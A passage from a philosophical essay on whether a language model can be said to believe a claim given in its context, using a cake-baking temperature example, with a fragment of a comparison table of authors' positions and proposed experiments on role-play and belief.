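| Herrmann and Levinstein | Left open | Not addressed | The model, if it has a suitable representation |
| Bigelow and colleagues | No | No, since the role can itself be the hypothesis | The model, in the sense of a probability |

A commitment's short duration is a weak reason to deny that it is a belief. A woman with severe amnesia might read a timetable, run for her train and forget the time by evening, but she would surely believe it while she was running. Soter's remark about believing something on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays concerns a person whose view changes although the evidence stays the same, but the model loses its only evidence for 450 °F, the document, when the conversation ends.

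Simultaneous conversations are harder to explain, because the same model can tell one user 450 °F while telling another 350 °F. If the believer is the model, meaning the weights that all conversations share, it seems to hold contradictory beliefs, whereas if the believer is the character in each conversation, both characters can be consistent. Soter mentions philosophers who think that human belief is fragmented and can vary with context. On their view, the contradiction might not rule out belief even for the model as a whole.

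Experiments could help resolve some of these disputes. Researchers could keep the cake document in the context and ask the model to write as a baker, then as a safety inspector, then as itself. If the model gave 450 °F only as the baker, the claim would belong to that role. If it gave 450 °F every time, the claim would not depend on any one role, though a defender of role-play could still reply that all these characters had read the same document. Experiments can also show whether contrary evidence or a change of purpose makes a model drop the claim, and whether the model uses the same representation for claims supplied in context and claims learned in training. Slocum and colleagues already judged prompted claims by how well they held up in tests rather than by how long they lasted.

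Other disputes would remain whatever the results. Two researchers could agree on everything a model does with 450 °F, and on every activation involved, and still disagree about whether a character can have beliefs or whether a probability over hypotheses counts as one. To settle this, they would have to decide what they want to use the word "belief" for. Someone choosing whether to rely on a chatbot for an afternoon's baking may reasonably count a commitment that lasts the afternoon, but someone who wants to know what the model will tell its next user needs a sense of "belief" that covers more than one conversation.
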